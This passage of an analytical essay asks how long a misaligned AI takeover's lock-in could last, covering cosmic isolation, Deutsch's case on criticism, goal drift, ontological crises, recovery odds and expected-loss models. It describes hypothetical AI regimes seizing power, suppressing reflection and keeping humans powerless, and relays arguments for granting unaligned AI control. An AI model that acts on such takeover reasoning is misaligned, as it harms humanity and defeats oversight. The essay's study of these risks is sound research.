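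If one power controlled the whole Local Group when this era began, the risk of disturbance by aliens would fall to zero and stay there. Permanence requires a hazard rate that falls in this way. About 85% of a trillion-year lock-in would take place in this era.

But the lock-in would first have to survive the 150 billion years until isolation, at least 75 times as long as Hanson and colleagues expect us to wait for aliens. Isolation would then preserve whatever division of territory already existed. It also wouldn't prevent change from within. The Local Group is about 10 million light-years wide, according to Torres, so exchanging a question and answer across it could still take 20 million years, and settlements there could continue to diverge.

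### Ending a lock-in or only dividing it

Delay, local drift and isolation would tend to split a lock-in rather than end it everywhere. If each of 1,000 settlements independently had a 99% chance of abandoning the original goal, the chance that at least one kept it would still be more than 99.99%. The goal would no longer control everything, but it would almost certainly survive somewhere, and strong defense could keep it in place there for a very long time.

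To end the lock-in everywhere, something would have to reach every settlement or be present in all of them from the start. Vacuum decay could reach all the settlements still close enough for light to travel between them, and a sufficiently powerful alien civilization might conquer them one by one. Any that remained would eventually run out of usable energy and stop. A flaw in the goal itself would be present from the start, because every expedition would carry it. Mathematics is the same at every star, so theorem-provers out of contact for a billion years could all discover the same result and abandon their goal because of it.

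## Would unforeseen problems defeat a goal that cannot be revised?

The theorem-provers can prepare for dangers they know about, such as asteroids and the aging Sun, but they can't prepare in the same way for a danger nobody has thought of. The physicist David Deutsch argues that a society survives such surprises only if its members keep criticizing their own ideas. If he is right, a regime that puts its goal beyond criticism has a weakness that backup copies and strong defenses can't fix.

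### Deutsch's argument

Deutsch made the argument about human societies in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). It has four steps:

1. Problems are inevitable. Knowledge is always infinitely far from complete, so every society eventually meets a situation that its knowledge doesn't cover.
2. Solving a new problem takes new knowledge. Anything the laws of nature allow is achievable with the right knowledge, so societies that fail do so because they lack it.
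3. New knowledge takes criticism. People guess at explanations and then look for faults in their guesses.
4. A society that suppresses criticism will therefore meet a problem it can't solve.

Deutsch's main example is Easter Island. He argues that every society makes mistakes, so if the islanders mismanaged their forests, as a popular account says, their failure to correct the mistake is what needs explaining. Times Higher Education's review, *The Beginning of Infinity*, mentions that he also contrasts Athens, where criticism and innovation flourished, with Sparta, which suppressed change.

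Planning ahead doesn't remove the difficulty, because the possible outcomes for a civilization depend on knowledge that doesn't exist yet. Nobody can list those outcomes and their probabilities, as a player can in Russian roulette. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) extends the point to single minds, arguing that the more someone forces a mind's creativity into one obsession, the worse that mind copes with unforeseen difficulties.

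The argument implies that a fatal problem will come but gives no date, and by Deutsch's own reasoning nobody could calculate one. The difference between 500 years and 500 million matters a great deal for a lock-in. The wait also depends on what the society knew when it stopped learning. Deutsch cites a risk of one in 250,000 per year that a large asteroid hits Earth. A society that stopped learning before it could deflect asteroids would have about a 98% chance of being hit within a million years, while one that stopped just after learning how might avoid every impact.

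Deutsch also gives some evidence that stagnation can last. He writes that prehistoric people lived in near stasis for hundreds of thousands of years because their cultures trained children to dread anything new. But these people lived in many separate groups, so when a problem destroyed one group, others with similar customs could survive. If a problem destroyed a single worldwide regime, there would be no other groups to carry on its customs.

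The theorem-provers might not need to suppress much criticism. *The Beginning of Infinity* describes subcultures, such as those of racists, that protect a few ideas from criticism but otherwise function normally. These subcultures can survive for a long time, until ideas from other fields happen to disrupt them. An AI regime could likewise question everything except its goal. Whether this arrangement would last depends on how well the regime could keep the goal apart from everything else it learned.

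### Can a mind question everything and keep its goal?

Deutsch thinks that an artificial general intelligence couldn't have a permanently fixed goal. He defines such an intelligence as a mind that can create new explanations of anything, as humans can. He argues that objectives are ideas like any others, so such a mind can criticize and replace them. It could learn to win at chess, but it could also decide mid-game to play the most interesting move instead, or invent a different game. No one could prove in advance that it would never think a particular thought.

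Deutsch's followers, known as critical rationalists, apply this to AI alignment. Eli Tyre's *First Response to the Crit Rats about AI Risk* (2021) gives a summary of their view that they seem to have accepted. They hold that anyone who tries to fix an AI's values must either break its creativity or produce a kind of slave with frozen values. They concede that an AI might get stuck on some set of ideas for a while, as people do with neuroses, and do a lot of damage before it got unstuck. In their view, the AI would eventually outgrow a misaligned lock-in.

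The standard reply is Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. An agent can revise its beliefs and methods without limit while keeping the same goal, because a better understanding of the world also helps it achieve that goal.

Tyre explains how this could be true even of an agent that criticizes its goals. A student deciding whether to become a doctor might ask whether the job would make him happy, save lives or pay well. With each question, he tests the goal against something else he already cares about. If someone urges him to spend his life painting things orange, because the world would then contain more orange things, he can see that the argument is valid, but it doesn't move him. A theorem-prover could understand every argument for writing poetry and still care only about how many theorems the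 poems would produce.

This is a good answer to the claim that intelligence alone would dissolve a goal. Being able to consider any idea doesn't give an agent a reason to adopt it. Tyre still agrees with Deutsch's followers that an AI's goals would change over time, and adds as a further reason that an AI could edit its own code. The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of goals and intelligence are possible, so it doesn't imply that an agent will keep the goal it starts with.

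Whether criticism would change the goal depends on how the agent's goals support each other. Tyre says an agent may have terminal goals, which it values for their own sake, or goals that justify one another. If its goals justify one another, a series of reasonable revisions could leave it with very different goals. Suppose a theorem-prover values results that are new, elegant and useful. Because it values elegance and usefulness, it might decide to stop caring whether a result is new. Later, it might drop usefulness because the most useful results are ugly. The remaining goals would justify each change, but the theorem-prover would have lost two of its three original goals.

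It can also be hard to separate ends from means. The theorem-provers' axioms, the basic assumptions their proofs start from, look like tools they can replace with better ones. But the axioms also determine what counts as a theorem, so new axioms would change the goal.

### When the picture of the world is wrong

An AI's goal is defined in terms of a model of the world, and that model may turn out to be wrong. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, uses the term "ontological crisis" for what happens when an agent adopts a new model in which its goal no longer has a clear meaning. For example, an agent that knows only classical physics might have the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, which it understands in terms of how atoms move. If it switches to quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms as clearly defined objects. LessWrong's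 *Ontological crisis* gives the human example of a believer who loses faith in God and has to rebuild their preferences around a new view of the world.

De Blanc's simplest example is an agent that thinks it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. The obvious answer is to stand in the fifth. On a more strained reading of the goal, the agent might choose the fourth, because the corridor is longer than it expected. The original goal doesn't settle which is right, because the agent never considered a fifth place.

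To translate the goal, de Blanc looked for the closest match between the two models. His program assigned each place in the new corridor a set of probabilities of corresponding to each place in the old one. It adjusted them until each model could predict, as accurately as possible, what the other said would happen when the agent moved and what it would see. The value of a new place *s* is then

*U*new(*s*) = Σ *P*(*o* | *s*) *U*old(*o*),

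where *o* runs over the old places. The best result from ten runs matched the new right-hand end with the old one, so the agent should stand in the fifth place.

The method would have translated other goals less accurately. In the same result, the middle of the new corridor matched the old second and third places about equally. If the agent had wanted to stand in the old second place, the new second place would have been worth 1 and the middle about 0.5, although the original goal had no intermediate values. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc, and it is impractical for large models.

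The theorem-provers would face a harder case if they found that their axioms contradicted each other. In standard logic, a contradiction makes it possible to prove every statement, so if they kept the old axioms, their proofs would be worthless. They could repair the axioms, but different repairs would produce different sets of theorems. Something like this happened in 1902, when Bertrand Russell told Gottlob Frege of a contradiction in the system on which Frege had tried to base arithmetic. Mathematicians went on to develop several rival foundations, but kept nearly all of ordinary arithmetic. A crisis can therefore leave most of a goal intact and still divide those who share it. If half the copies chose one repair and half another, the disagreement might threaten the regime more than either choice would.

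Some concepts are easier to carry over than others. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two models that make the same predictions about two sets of observations, where each model's hidden variables explain every connection between the sets. They prove that a concept from one model is guaranteed to be recoverable from the other only if each set of observations alone is enough to work out the concept's value, and if, once that value is known, neither set provides further information about the other.

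The temperature of a gas at equilibrium passes both tests, at least approximately. We can learn the temperature from any large enough portion of the gas, and once we know it, the details of one portion give us no further information about a distant one. A quantum model that met the theorem's assumptions would therefore still contain the temperature in some form, so switching to quantum physics may threaten the goal of de Blanc's classical agent less than it seems. But Wentworth and Lorell note that such concepts don't always exist. Their theorem also requires both models to make the same predictions, and an agent often changes its model because the old one predicted badly. For example, the corridor agent's two models give different predictions for how many steps it takes to cross.

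An AI might avoid translating its goal by judging outcomes in its old terms and using the new model only for predictions. Similarly, people who learn that their bodies are made of particles still care about pain, without deciding which arrangements of particles count as pain. This works as long as the old terms still apply, but it fails when the AI has to choose between outcomes that it can't distinguish in those terms, or that are impossible under its old model.

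Gillis, in *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises*, goes further and argues that an AI that can do pioneering science must be open to crises of this kind and hence to value drift, which would largely rule out AIs that turn the universe into paper clips. An AI too rigid for such crises could not model humans well or exploit unexpected discoveries, so people could notice it and destroy it. Gillis's conclusion seems too strong, because a crisis forces an AI to reinterpret its goal but not to consider every possible goal. A paper-clip maker that learned quantum physics would have to decide what counted as a paper clip, and most of the plausible answers would be just as bad for humans.

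### Arguments that fool everyone

An AI could also lose its goal while believing it was still pursuing it. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI and philosophy, raised this possibility in the comments on *AGI and Lock-in*. For example, a civilization that has locked in the aim of creating as much pleasure as possible might fill space with "hedonium", matter arranged to produce pleasure efficiently. One of its AI systems then finds a seemingly convincing argument that a new design would produce twice as much pleasure. But the argument exploits a reasoning flaw widespread among the civilization's AI systems, and the new design is optimized for something else.

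A majority vote wouldn't help, and neither would an unchanged copy of the original AI if it had the same flaw. Locking in one exact design of hedonium might not protect the civilization either, because that design might already be faulty, and a bad argument could still mislead the AI systems about how to make more of it. Dai's example is a mistaken argument for acausal trade, in which agents that can never communicate cooperate by predicting each other's choices.

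A filter that checked such arguments for errors in reasoning might have the same blind spot as the systems it protected. One of the paper's authors suggested that a regime could instead be "unreasonably conservative". Most of its AI systems would do narrow jobs, a few would work on technology, and none would do anything resembling ethics or philosophy. The author added that this seemed like a bad idea. Dai doubted that a regime could separate philosophy from technology so neatly, because deciding how to use a new technology safely often raises philosophical questions.

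A filter could also reject conclusions without judging the arguments for them. The theorem-provers might refuse ever to change their proof checker, however good the case for doing so. This would block good arguments as well as bad ones, including a proof that the checker had a bug. It would also protect only what the regime had thought to list. If one dangerous argument came up each year and the filter missed one in 10,000, about 100 would get through in a million years.

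Dai's objection is mainly about how much lock-in might sacrifice. Dai argued that if the only safe method wasted 99% of the universe's potential value, knowing this would be more important than knowing that the method was feasible. Dai then conceded that lock-in already seemed fairly clearly feasible for someone willing to accept extreme sacrifices.

The author was also more optimistic about civilizations that do want to think, because they could repeat their reasoning under many conditions and have many people and AI systems review it. With open minds and enough time, they would probably find their mistakes. The author worried more about civilizations strongly attached to their current views. A misaligned AI might be open-minded about engineering but refuse to consider that its goal was confused, and Dai's kind of error would do the most damage there.

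### Keep learning or stop?

An AI regime that keeps learning therefore risks an ontological crisis or a misleading argument that changes its goal, while one that stops learning risks meeting a problem that it can't solve. These risks make a lasting lock-in unlikely only if both are high, because a regime needs only one safe option.

The regime could also stagnate most of the time and learn only when it had to. Suppose that once every 10,000 years it meets a problem it can't solve with what it knows. Each time, it starts up a stored team of AI researchers, who solve the problem but have a 1% chance of changing the regime's goal. Over a million years, it would need them about 100 times and have a 37% chance of keeping its goal. If it learned continuously instead, with a 1% risk per century of its goal changing, its chance of keeping the goal for a million years would be less than one in 10^43.

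This plan assumes the researchers would always find the answer in time, which Deutsch considers a mistake. He argues that preparing for the unforeseeable requires rapid progress and as much wealth as possible beforehand. A stagnant regime would have to begin its research after the problem appeared. Still, unlike the static societies of the past, whose members had lost the ability to innovate, it could store copies of creative minds and keep them from influencing anything until it needed them.

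Finnveden and colleagues think that stagnation could be enough for a lock-in to last millions of years on Earth. A regime might not have to give up technological progress, since they consider purely technological progress unlikely to change its values. They add that a value system that would not survive philosophical reflection could still last if the regime prevented that reflection.

How often a stagnant regime would meet new kinds of problems depends largely on whether it has rivals, because a rival that keeps learning can invent weapons the regime has never imagined. Without rivals, most surprises would have to come from nature or from the regime's own activity, as with the rot that Hanson describes in complex systems. Part of Deutsch's view helps the defenders of lock-in here. He describes people as problem-solvers whose solutions are unsustainable and lead to the next problem, so a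 society that stopped innovating would create fewer problems, though it would also lose much of its ability to solve them.

None of this rules out a natural danger that strikes once in ten million years and no existing technology can stop. But most million-year lock-ins would never face such a danger. Deutsch's argument is much more convincing against a regime that has active rivals, or must last for billions of years, than against a stagnant ruler alone on Earth.

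The theorem-provers couldn't stagnate completely, because they want new mathematics. They could freeze their engineering and politics, but their mathematicians would keep exploring ideas that nobody had checked for danger.

### Would reflection lead to good goals?

If an AI did keep questioning its goal, the lock-in might end well. Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks, and some of them expect a sufficiently intelligent AI to discover, for example, that suffering is bad. Deutsch holds that there is an objective difference between right and wrong, and his followers expect creative minds to improve their goals through criticism. AIs that began with very different goals might then converge on good ones, much as scientists in different countries arrive at the same theory.

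Convergence could happen without moral truths. Assadi distinguishes realist moral convergence from a subjectivist kind, in which morality depends on attitudes but people's attitudes grow more alike. The subjectivist kind offers less hope with a misaligned AI, because humans start with much in common and the AI may share very little of it.

Finnveden and colleagues mention another route, evidential cooperation in large worlds. In a big enough universe, an AI may have many distant counterparts that reason as it does. If it treats its own choice as evidence of theirs, it may help agents with other goals because it expects similar agents elsewhere to help with its own. The theorem-provers might then use some resources for human welfare without caring about humans. This depends on disputed views about rational choice, and on humans being among those the AI had reason to help.

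Tyre's orange-paint example illustrates the main obstacle to moral convergence. A theorem-prover could become an expert in ethics, know that its rule was wrong and carry on, because avoiding wrongdoing was never one of its goals. Some philosophers reply that nobody can sincerely judge an act to be wrong without feeling at least some motivation to avoid it. If they are right, the theorem-prover isn't making a sincere moral judgment, but it would still be in charge and have no more reason to change. An AI that expected moral reflection to change its goal could ban the study of ethics, with little effect on its work on theorems.

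A hostile takeover would be evidence against rapid convergence. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that reflection reliably makes powerful AI systems good, and that a hostile takeover would be ten times less likely if it did. After a hostile takeover, they should lower that probability to about 9%. Reflection might still change the AI later, but an AI intelligent enough to take over the world would probably have already encountered the most obvious moral arguments.

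## What would follow if a misaligned lock-in ended?

Suppose the theorem-provers lost power after 10,000 years. The people who died in the takeover would still be dead, and whoever controlled the factories and weapons next would decide what happened to everyone else. A recovery, meaning a return to a future about as good as the one humanity lost, would depend on what replaced the regime.

Karnofsky divides long-run futures into three kinds. In a chosen lock-in, a government or coalition fixes whatever features of society it likes. In predictable competition, rivalry continues and the most ambitious and aggressive agents come to fill the galaxy, so the outcome is foreseeable even though nobody picked it. In true dynamism, the future stays open, perhaps because someone has taken measures to keep it open. The possible successors to a misaligned regime fit into these categories roughly as follows:

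| What replaces the lock-in | Usual cause | Kind of future |
|---|---|---|
| Other goals unrelated to human ones | Learning, faulty successors, a reinterpreted goal | Chosen lock-in if the new goals last, otherwise dynamism |
| Agents devoted to expansion | Selection | Predictable competition |
| Several rival powers | Distance, breakaway copies | Competition, or many separate lock-ins if defense is strong |
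| Collapse | Correlated failure, rot, an unforeseen problem | Dynamism, at least at first |
| Aliens | Contact in space | Any of the three |
| Good values | Reflection | Chosen lock-in or protected dynamism |

### Drift to other goals

When a regime's goals drift, the same machines usually stay in charge. Machines that came to prefer writing poetry to proving theorems would still have a use for the land where the surviving humans live. Ord thinks it is unclear whether a civilization's values would generally drift for better or worse. If a regime is already indifferent to humans, most changes in its goals would make little difference to them. Some would make their situation worse, such as a new interest in experimenting on conscious minds.

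A random walk illustrates why aimless drift would seldom reach human values. In this model, each possible goal is a point on a grid, with one dimension for each way in which goals can differ. The AI's goal starts one step from human values, and each change moves it one step in a random direction. On a two-dimensional grid, the goal is certain to reach human values eventually. The chance that it ever does falls to about 34% in three dimensions and about 0.5% in 100.

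Nearly all of that 0.5% comes from the first step, which has one chance in 200 of going the right way. If it goes any other way, the chance of ever reaching human values drops to about one in 20,000. Starting farther away also lowers the chance. Even in three dimensions, a goal that starts ten steps from human values has only about a 3% chance of reaching them.

These numbers are not estimates for real AI systems, because real goals differ from a random walk in several ways. Many different goals would be good for humans, which improves the odds of reaching one. The steps also wouldn't be random, since selection would push them toward growth and moral reflection might pull them toward something better. And a finite machine can have only finitely many goals, so a walk that never stopped could eventually visit them all. But if goals differed in just 100 yes-or-no features and one feature changed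 each year, finding a particular combination would take around 10^30 years. Ord expects stars to stop forming within 100 trillion (10^14) years.

Even if an AI's values drifted into line with human values only briefly, that could be enough. Unlike a random walk, which leaves any point on its next step, an AI that came to care about humans would have a reason to stop its values from drifting further, or to give power back.

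### Agents devoted to expansion

If selection ended the lock-in, recovery would be unlikely, because agents that set resources aside for humans would grow more slowly than agents that didn't. Stopping the competition later might not help either. Assadi points out that competition can change what the competitors value, so if they ever get to choose their future, their choice will reflect values that competition has already shaped. For example, after a million years of rivalry, the descendants of the theorem-provers might form a world government and use it to expand faster.

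Such a future need not be worthless. Today's world contains many good things even though it is largely a product of evolution. Assadi replies that being good at competing and being morally good are different properties, so it would be strange if they matched perfectly. He uses Allan Dafoe's term "value erosion" for the possibility that competition permanently destroys most of the value the future could have had.

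How good the outcome was would depend heavily on whether the competitors were conscious and, if so, what they experienced. Assadi suggests that digital minds might evolve more joy in their work or more fear of underperforming, either of which could make them more productive. Humans would not regain control in either case, but a galaxy of joyful workers would be far better than one of frightened workers.

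### A split into rival powers

Distance or a rebellion by some of the copies could split the regime into factions. This might help humans slightly, since one faction might have friendlier goals than the others or want allies. But people without an army or industry would have little to offer, and a war between AI powers could easily kill them.

A split gives good values more chances to appear somewhere. Suppose each of 1,000 factions independently has a 0.5% chance of acquiring humane goals. The chance that at least one does is over 99%, but on average only five will. Most of the territory would still belong to factions with no interest in human welfare, and strong defenses could stop the humane factions from changing that.

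The end of central rule could lead to another lock-in. If many independent groups then sent out waves of colonists in different directions, global coordination might become permanently impossible. Finnveden and colleagues count this kind of split as a lock-in event.

The value of a humane faction would also depend on when it arose. Ord notes that ideology and war can spread between galaxy groups until the expansion of space isolates them. After that, a humane settlement would be safe from hostile societies in other groups, but it couldn't help anyone living under them.

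### Collapse, with and without survivors

Surviving humans would matter most if the lock-in ended in collapse. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* describes an AI that disempowers humanity and creates a future of almost no value, but conserves humans "as we have done with giant pandas". It classes this as an existential catastrophe even though humans survive. If a shared software flaw then shut the regime down, those survivors might rebuild.

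Humans would have a much better chance of recovering after 100 years of lock-in, when some of them might still know how to run a power station, than after 100,000, when they might not even want to. MacAskill argues that a ruler able to design its subjects wouldn't need to watch them, because it could make people who sincerely endorse the regime. If the regime collapsed, humans bred for docility over thousands of generations might try to restore it.

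Any survivors who rebuilt an advanced civilization would face the same danger again. They would need to solve the alignment problem or decide not to build powerful AI. Working copies of the misaligned AI might also remain in the ruins of the old system.

If nobody survived, stored records could matter instead. An archive of human genomes, libraries and perhaps scanned brains would take up little space, and error correction could preserve it for a very long time. But a complete collapse would stop the error correction, and someone would have to read the archive and want to rebuild from it. Records would therefore help most if a later ruler had good values. That ruler might be able to use them to recreate humans, but not the particular people who died, unless it had scans of their brains and a copy of a person counts as that person.

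Another species might also take our place. MacAskill thinks that if humans went extinct but most other mammals survived, there is a more than 50% chance that another species would develop high intelligence and rebuild civilization in the hundreds of millions of years that Earth remains habitable. If none did, he puts the chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe at around 50%. If both chances are 50%, the chance that either another species or aliens would replace us is about 75%.

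The estimate for another species is much weaker after an AI takeover. It depends on extinction leaving Earth free, but AIs that killed everyone would still be there, using the land and able to stop any rival long before it learned to make tools. Another species would get its chance only if the AIs disappeared completely and early enough, and left enough mammals alive. A regime that covered the continents with computers for 500 million years might leave too few mammals and too little time. MacAskill warns in a footnote in Forethought's *better futures*, a collection of essays, that even without an AI, the most likely causes of our extinction would also seriously threaten Earth's long-term habitability.

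A new civilization would count as a recovery only if it turned out about as good as ours would have been. MacAskill mentions that someone who thinks we can't predict how good it would be might expect it to be equally good on average. Most people would probably still prefer a civilization descended from humans, but it is hard to say how much of that preference is just loyalty to our own species.

### Displacement by aliens

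MacAskill notes in Forethought's collection that an AI civilization would also plausibly keep aliens from settling in our region.

Contact with aliens might therefore take distant galaxies from the regime without ending its rule over the Milky Way. Olson (2016), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, modeled how two expanding civilizations limit each other and what kind of boundary forms between them. Almost any civilization we could plausibly detect at a cosmological distance would limit our own later expansion to some extent, and the same geometry applies to an AI civilization.

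If aliens did conquer the regime, the outcome would depend on their values. They might free the surviving humans, ignore them or treat them as the enemy's property. Contact could also restart competition that the regime had suppressed. Assadi credits Lukas Finnveden with observing that the problem of controlling competition recurs whenever civilizations from different planets meet. Two powers that had each kept order at home might then have to become more expansionist to survive each other.

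### Convergence on good values

The prospects are best if the lock-in ends because the AI reflects on its values and changes them, since humans could then recover without having to defeat anyone. An AI that came to care about people could protect the survivors, return control to them and use its archives to bring back some of what it had destroyed. It could also make the future go well if no humans were left.

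There is little reason to expect this. In another essay in Forethought's collection, MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that a society looks unlikely to converge widely on the right moral views and be motivated to act on them. They are discussing societies that start from human values, so the outlook is probably worse for an AI that never shared those values.

MacAskill and Moorhouse are more hopeful about partial convergence combined with trade, in which some actors have good values and bargain with the rest. This could also happen among AI powers. A reformed faction might give the theorem-provers a distant galaxy, where they could prove far more theorems, in return for leaving Earth alone. But such a bargain requires several powers that can enforce agreements, and under a single ruler that hasn't changed its mind, the good minority has nothing to trade.

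### Losses that nothing later can reverse

Even if the AI's values changed completely, some losses would be permanent. Nobody could undo what people and animals had already suffered. Most of the dead would have left no record detailed enough to restore them, and neither would many extinct species, including those that scientists never described. Fuel that had been burned could not be used again.

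The expansion of space would also have carried some galaxies permanently out of reach. *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) notes that most of the galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field, a long-exposure photograph of a tiny patch of sky, are already so far away that we will never see them as they are today. Nothing we send out now could ever reach them either.

Ord calculates that the region we can still affect contains about 20 billion galaxies and loses about one part in five billion of its volume each year, or roughly three galaxies. The share lost grows with the delay:

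| Delay before leaving | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| 1 million years | 0.02% |
| 100 million years | 2% |
| 1 billion years | 20% |
| 10 billion years | 80% |

A million-year lock-in that kept everyone on Earth would thus put about four million galaxies out of reach, leaving 99.98% of those we could have reached. A billion-year lock-in would put about four billion out of reach. The percentages are nearly the same for any ship speed between 2% and 100% of light speed. Like the dates for the era of isolation, they rest on the assumption that the expansion of space keeps accelerating.

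If the regime did send out ships, it could settle distant galaxies that ships launched after a recovery could never reach. Suppose the theorem-provers launched at once and the goals on Earth changed for the better a billion years later. New ships traveling at the same speed could reach only about 80% of the volume that the first wave could settle. The outer fifth would stay with the theorem-provers unless their goals changed too. Because of Olson's limit on communication, Earth might never learn whether they had.

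The regime might leave behind a larger share of the energy than of the galaxies. Stars will radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light, according to Ord, so wasted starlight is a small part of the energy a civilization might use. A patient regime that wanted to prove theorems would also have a reason to save its energy. Erasing a bit of information takes less energy at lower temperatures, and in 500 billion years the background radiation of space will be about a trillionth as warm as now. The same energy could then support up to a trillion times as much computation, if anyone can build hardware that works in such cold. A regime that was waiting for this and fell after a billion years could leave most of its fuel to its successors, while an impatient regime might have used up everything within reach.

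### Would the instability last?

Several of these outcomes leave the future open at first, but good values may not have unlimited time to win. Finnveden and colleagues argue that, like Tomasik's golf ball, a society with some fixed chance each year of entering a stable state should eventually end up in one. Karnofsky adds that a society that rejects lock-in keeps getting new opportunities to change its mind, but if it embraces lock-in for just a few years, it may never get another.

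The end of a misaligned lock-in would then restart a lottery, and more time wouldn't improve the odds. Suppose that in each century there is a 0.9% chance of falling into a bad permanent state and a 0.1% chance of falling into a good one. The instability lasts 10,000 years on average, and the chance that it ends well is

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9) = 10%.

If both chances were ten times smaller, the instability would last ten times as long, but the chance of a good ending would still be 10%. That chance depends on how likely the good states are relative to the bad ones, which in turn depends on who holds power while things are unsettled. If humans regained control after an early collapse, the odds could be much better than if power were split among factions of AI systems that had never cared about people.

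Skeptics can object that this argument assumes what they deny, that a society can enter a state it never leaves. But a weaker version doesn't require permanent states. Suppose a society has a 1% chance per century of entering a lock-in, and each lock-in has a one-in-a-million chance per century of ending. Lock-ins would then last 100 million years on average, and the open periods between them 10,000 years. Over the long run, the society would spend about 99.99% of its time locked in, so almost everyone would live under a lock-in even though every lock-in eventually ends.

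The argument is weaker if the chance of entering a lock-in falls fast enough over time, because an open future could then last forever, just as a regime with a falling hazard rate could. But something would have to cause that decline, such as an institution that prevented anyone from seizing permanent control. Finnveden and colleagues observe that a world where lock-in has become permanently unlikely has probably already stabilized to some minimal degree. Lasting dynamism of the kind Karnofsky describes might therefore need a safeguard that is itself very hard to remove. After an AI takeover, someone would have to build that safeguard before the next regime took hold.

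## How much does impermanence reduce the stakes?

The total loss from a takeover by the theorem-provers depends on how long they rule, what follows their rule, and how long a human-led future would have stayed good. If they lost power after a million years, they would have ruled for only a thousandth of the billion years that complex life on Earth may have left. Judged by duration alone, the takeover would look almost unimportant in the long run.

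### A simple model

Suppose civilization has exactly a billion years left, and each year is either good, with a value of 1, or bad, with a value of 0. Every year under the theorem-provers is bad. Let *f* be the share of the billion years that the lock-in takes up, and *R* the chance of a recovery that keeps every later year good. If humans would otherwise have kept the future good throughout, the takeover's expected cost, as a share of the total, is

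1 − *R*(1 − *f*).

For a million-year lock-in, *f* is 0.1%. The expected loss is then 0.1% if recovery is certain, about 90% if recovery has a 10% chance, and 100% if recovery is impossible.

When recovery is unlikely, the length of the lock-in hardly matters. With a one-in-ten chance of recovery, a lock-in of 1,000 years destroys 90% of the future's value, and one of 500 million years destroys 95%. Showing that a lock-in would be short therefore does little to lower the stakes unless something good is likely to follow. Most ways a lock-in could end leave humans without power, so a low *R* seems more plausible than a high one.

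A human-led future could also go wrong. Let *h* be the share of the billion years for which it would stay good, and suppose that it would then face the same odds as the world after a lock-in: a chance *R* that the remaining years are good, and otherwise none of them. The takeover's expected cost becomes

*Rf* + (1 − *R*)*h*.

For a million-year lock-in, this gives:

| How long a human-led future would stay good | Recovery certain | 50% chance | 10% chance | Recovery impossible |
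|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion years | 0.1% | 50% | 90% | 100% |
| 100 million years | 0.1% | 5% | 9% | 10% |
| 10 million years | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.9% | 1% |
| 1 million years | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

In the bottom row, the chance of recovery makes no difference. The only loss from the takeover is the million good years that humans would have had, because both futures lead to the same mix of outcomes after that.

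In these figures, every bad year has zero value. All the losses would halve if bad years were worth half as much as good ones, and double if bad years were as bad as good years are good.

### Would human values have lasted?

The skeptics' case is strongest in the bottom row. Robin Hanson argues in *AI is Acceleration* that most worries about AI are really worries about the future, which AI might only bring forward. Throughout history, descendants have changed their values even when their ancestors disapproved, and have eventually become strong enough to win most conflicts with living ancestors. He expects this to continue with or without AI. Ancestors would need unprecedented power over their descendants to prevent it.

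In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson (2025) turns this into an objection to a well-known argument for AI doom. In Hanson's paraphrase, nobody can predict from an AI's training what it will want once it is powerful, and most of the things it might want would lead it to kill us. Hanson replies that the same reasoning applies to any descendants changed by selection or training, including human ones, so it proves far too much. Some people answer that AI would change faster, but Hanson doubts that calendar time matters more than how much the beings have experienced. Others answer that human desires are harder to reshape, but Hanson thinks culture makes humans quite pliable too.

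AI systems might also inherit much from us. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), Hanson observes that people are giving AI systems tendencies to express and value things like laughter, friendship, music, law and liberty. He argues that for at least 10,000 years humans have passed on most of what shapes their behavior through culture, not DNA, and by that standard AI systems are our descendants.

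Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, argues in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* that privileging human values over AI values is largely arbitrary from an impartial point of view. We let children inherit the world even though they don't share our exact values, and Barnett would likewise give unaligned AI systems legal rights and some control over the future.

These arguments reduce the stakes in different ways. If human values would drift, the good alternative would not last as long, so *h* is smaller. If AI systems resemble us, or if their own interests count, then years under their rule have some value. A world of conscious theorem-provers who enjoy their work might be worth a great deal. The second argument is weaker if the theorem-provers feel nothing, or if training on mathematics gave them little of the culture that Hanson describes.

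The figure of 0.1% also depends on both futures ending in the same mix of outcomes. Suppose the rest of the future had a 20% chance of going well after human values drifted, but only a 10% chance after a lock-in. The loss from the takeover would then be about 10% of the total, a hundred times the original figure. This could easily happen if people whose values had drifted still cared about each other's happiness. Even if Hanson is right that values change, it doesn't follow that they would change into something equally bad.

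Human extinction could also cut a good future short. Toby Ord puts the chance of extinction or irreversible collapse this century at about one in six. Jebari and Adler (2025), in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, calculate that if this risk stayed constant, the chance of such a catastrophe within 1,000 years would be 84%. In that case, preventing one now would have considerable but not astronomical value, because another would probably follow soon.

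Jebari and Adler expect the risk to fall instead, because they think the world will probably come under global institutions that can settle disputes and prevent wars between great powers. They concede that the size of the reduction is hard to predict. Their argument is about survival, so it doesn't show that the survivors would keep good values.

It is hard to doubt that a bad future would last without also doubting that a good one would. Learning, selection and distance would act on human goals as well as an AI's, so someone who thinks these forces would destroy any lock-in should also expect a good future to be fragile. Someone who thinks technology could preserve almost any goal has reason to expect that a lock-in would last, and that a good future would too if humans stayed in control. A humane civilization might still choose not to make its values permanent, so that it could keep correcting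 them.

### A reason to seek more influence

Joe Carlsmith accepts Hanson's factual claims for the sake of argument and supposes that, even without AI, human values would drift until our descendants built a world we would find worthless even after careful thought. He replies that people who care about the future would then have reason to seek more influence over it. The threat from human drift wouldn't make an AI takeover acceptable.

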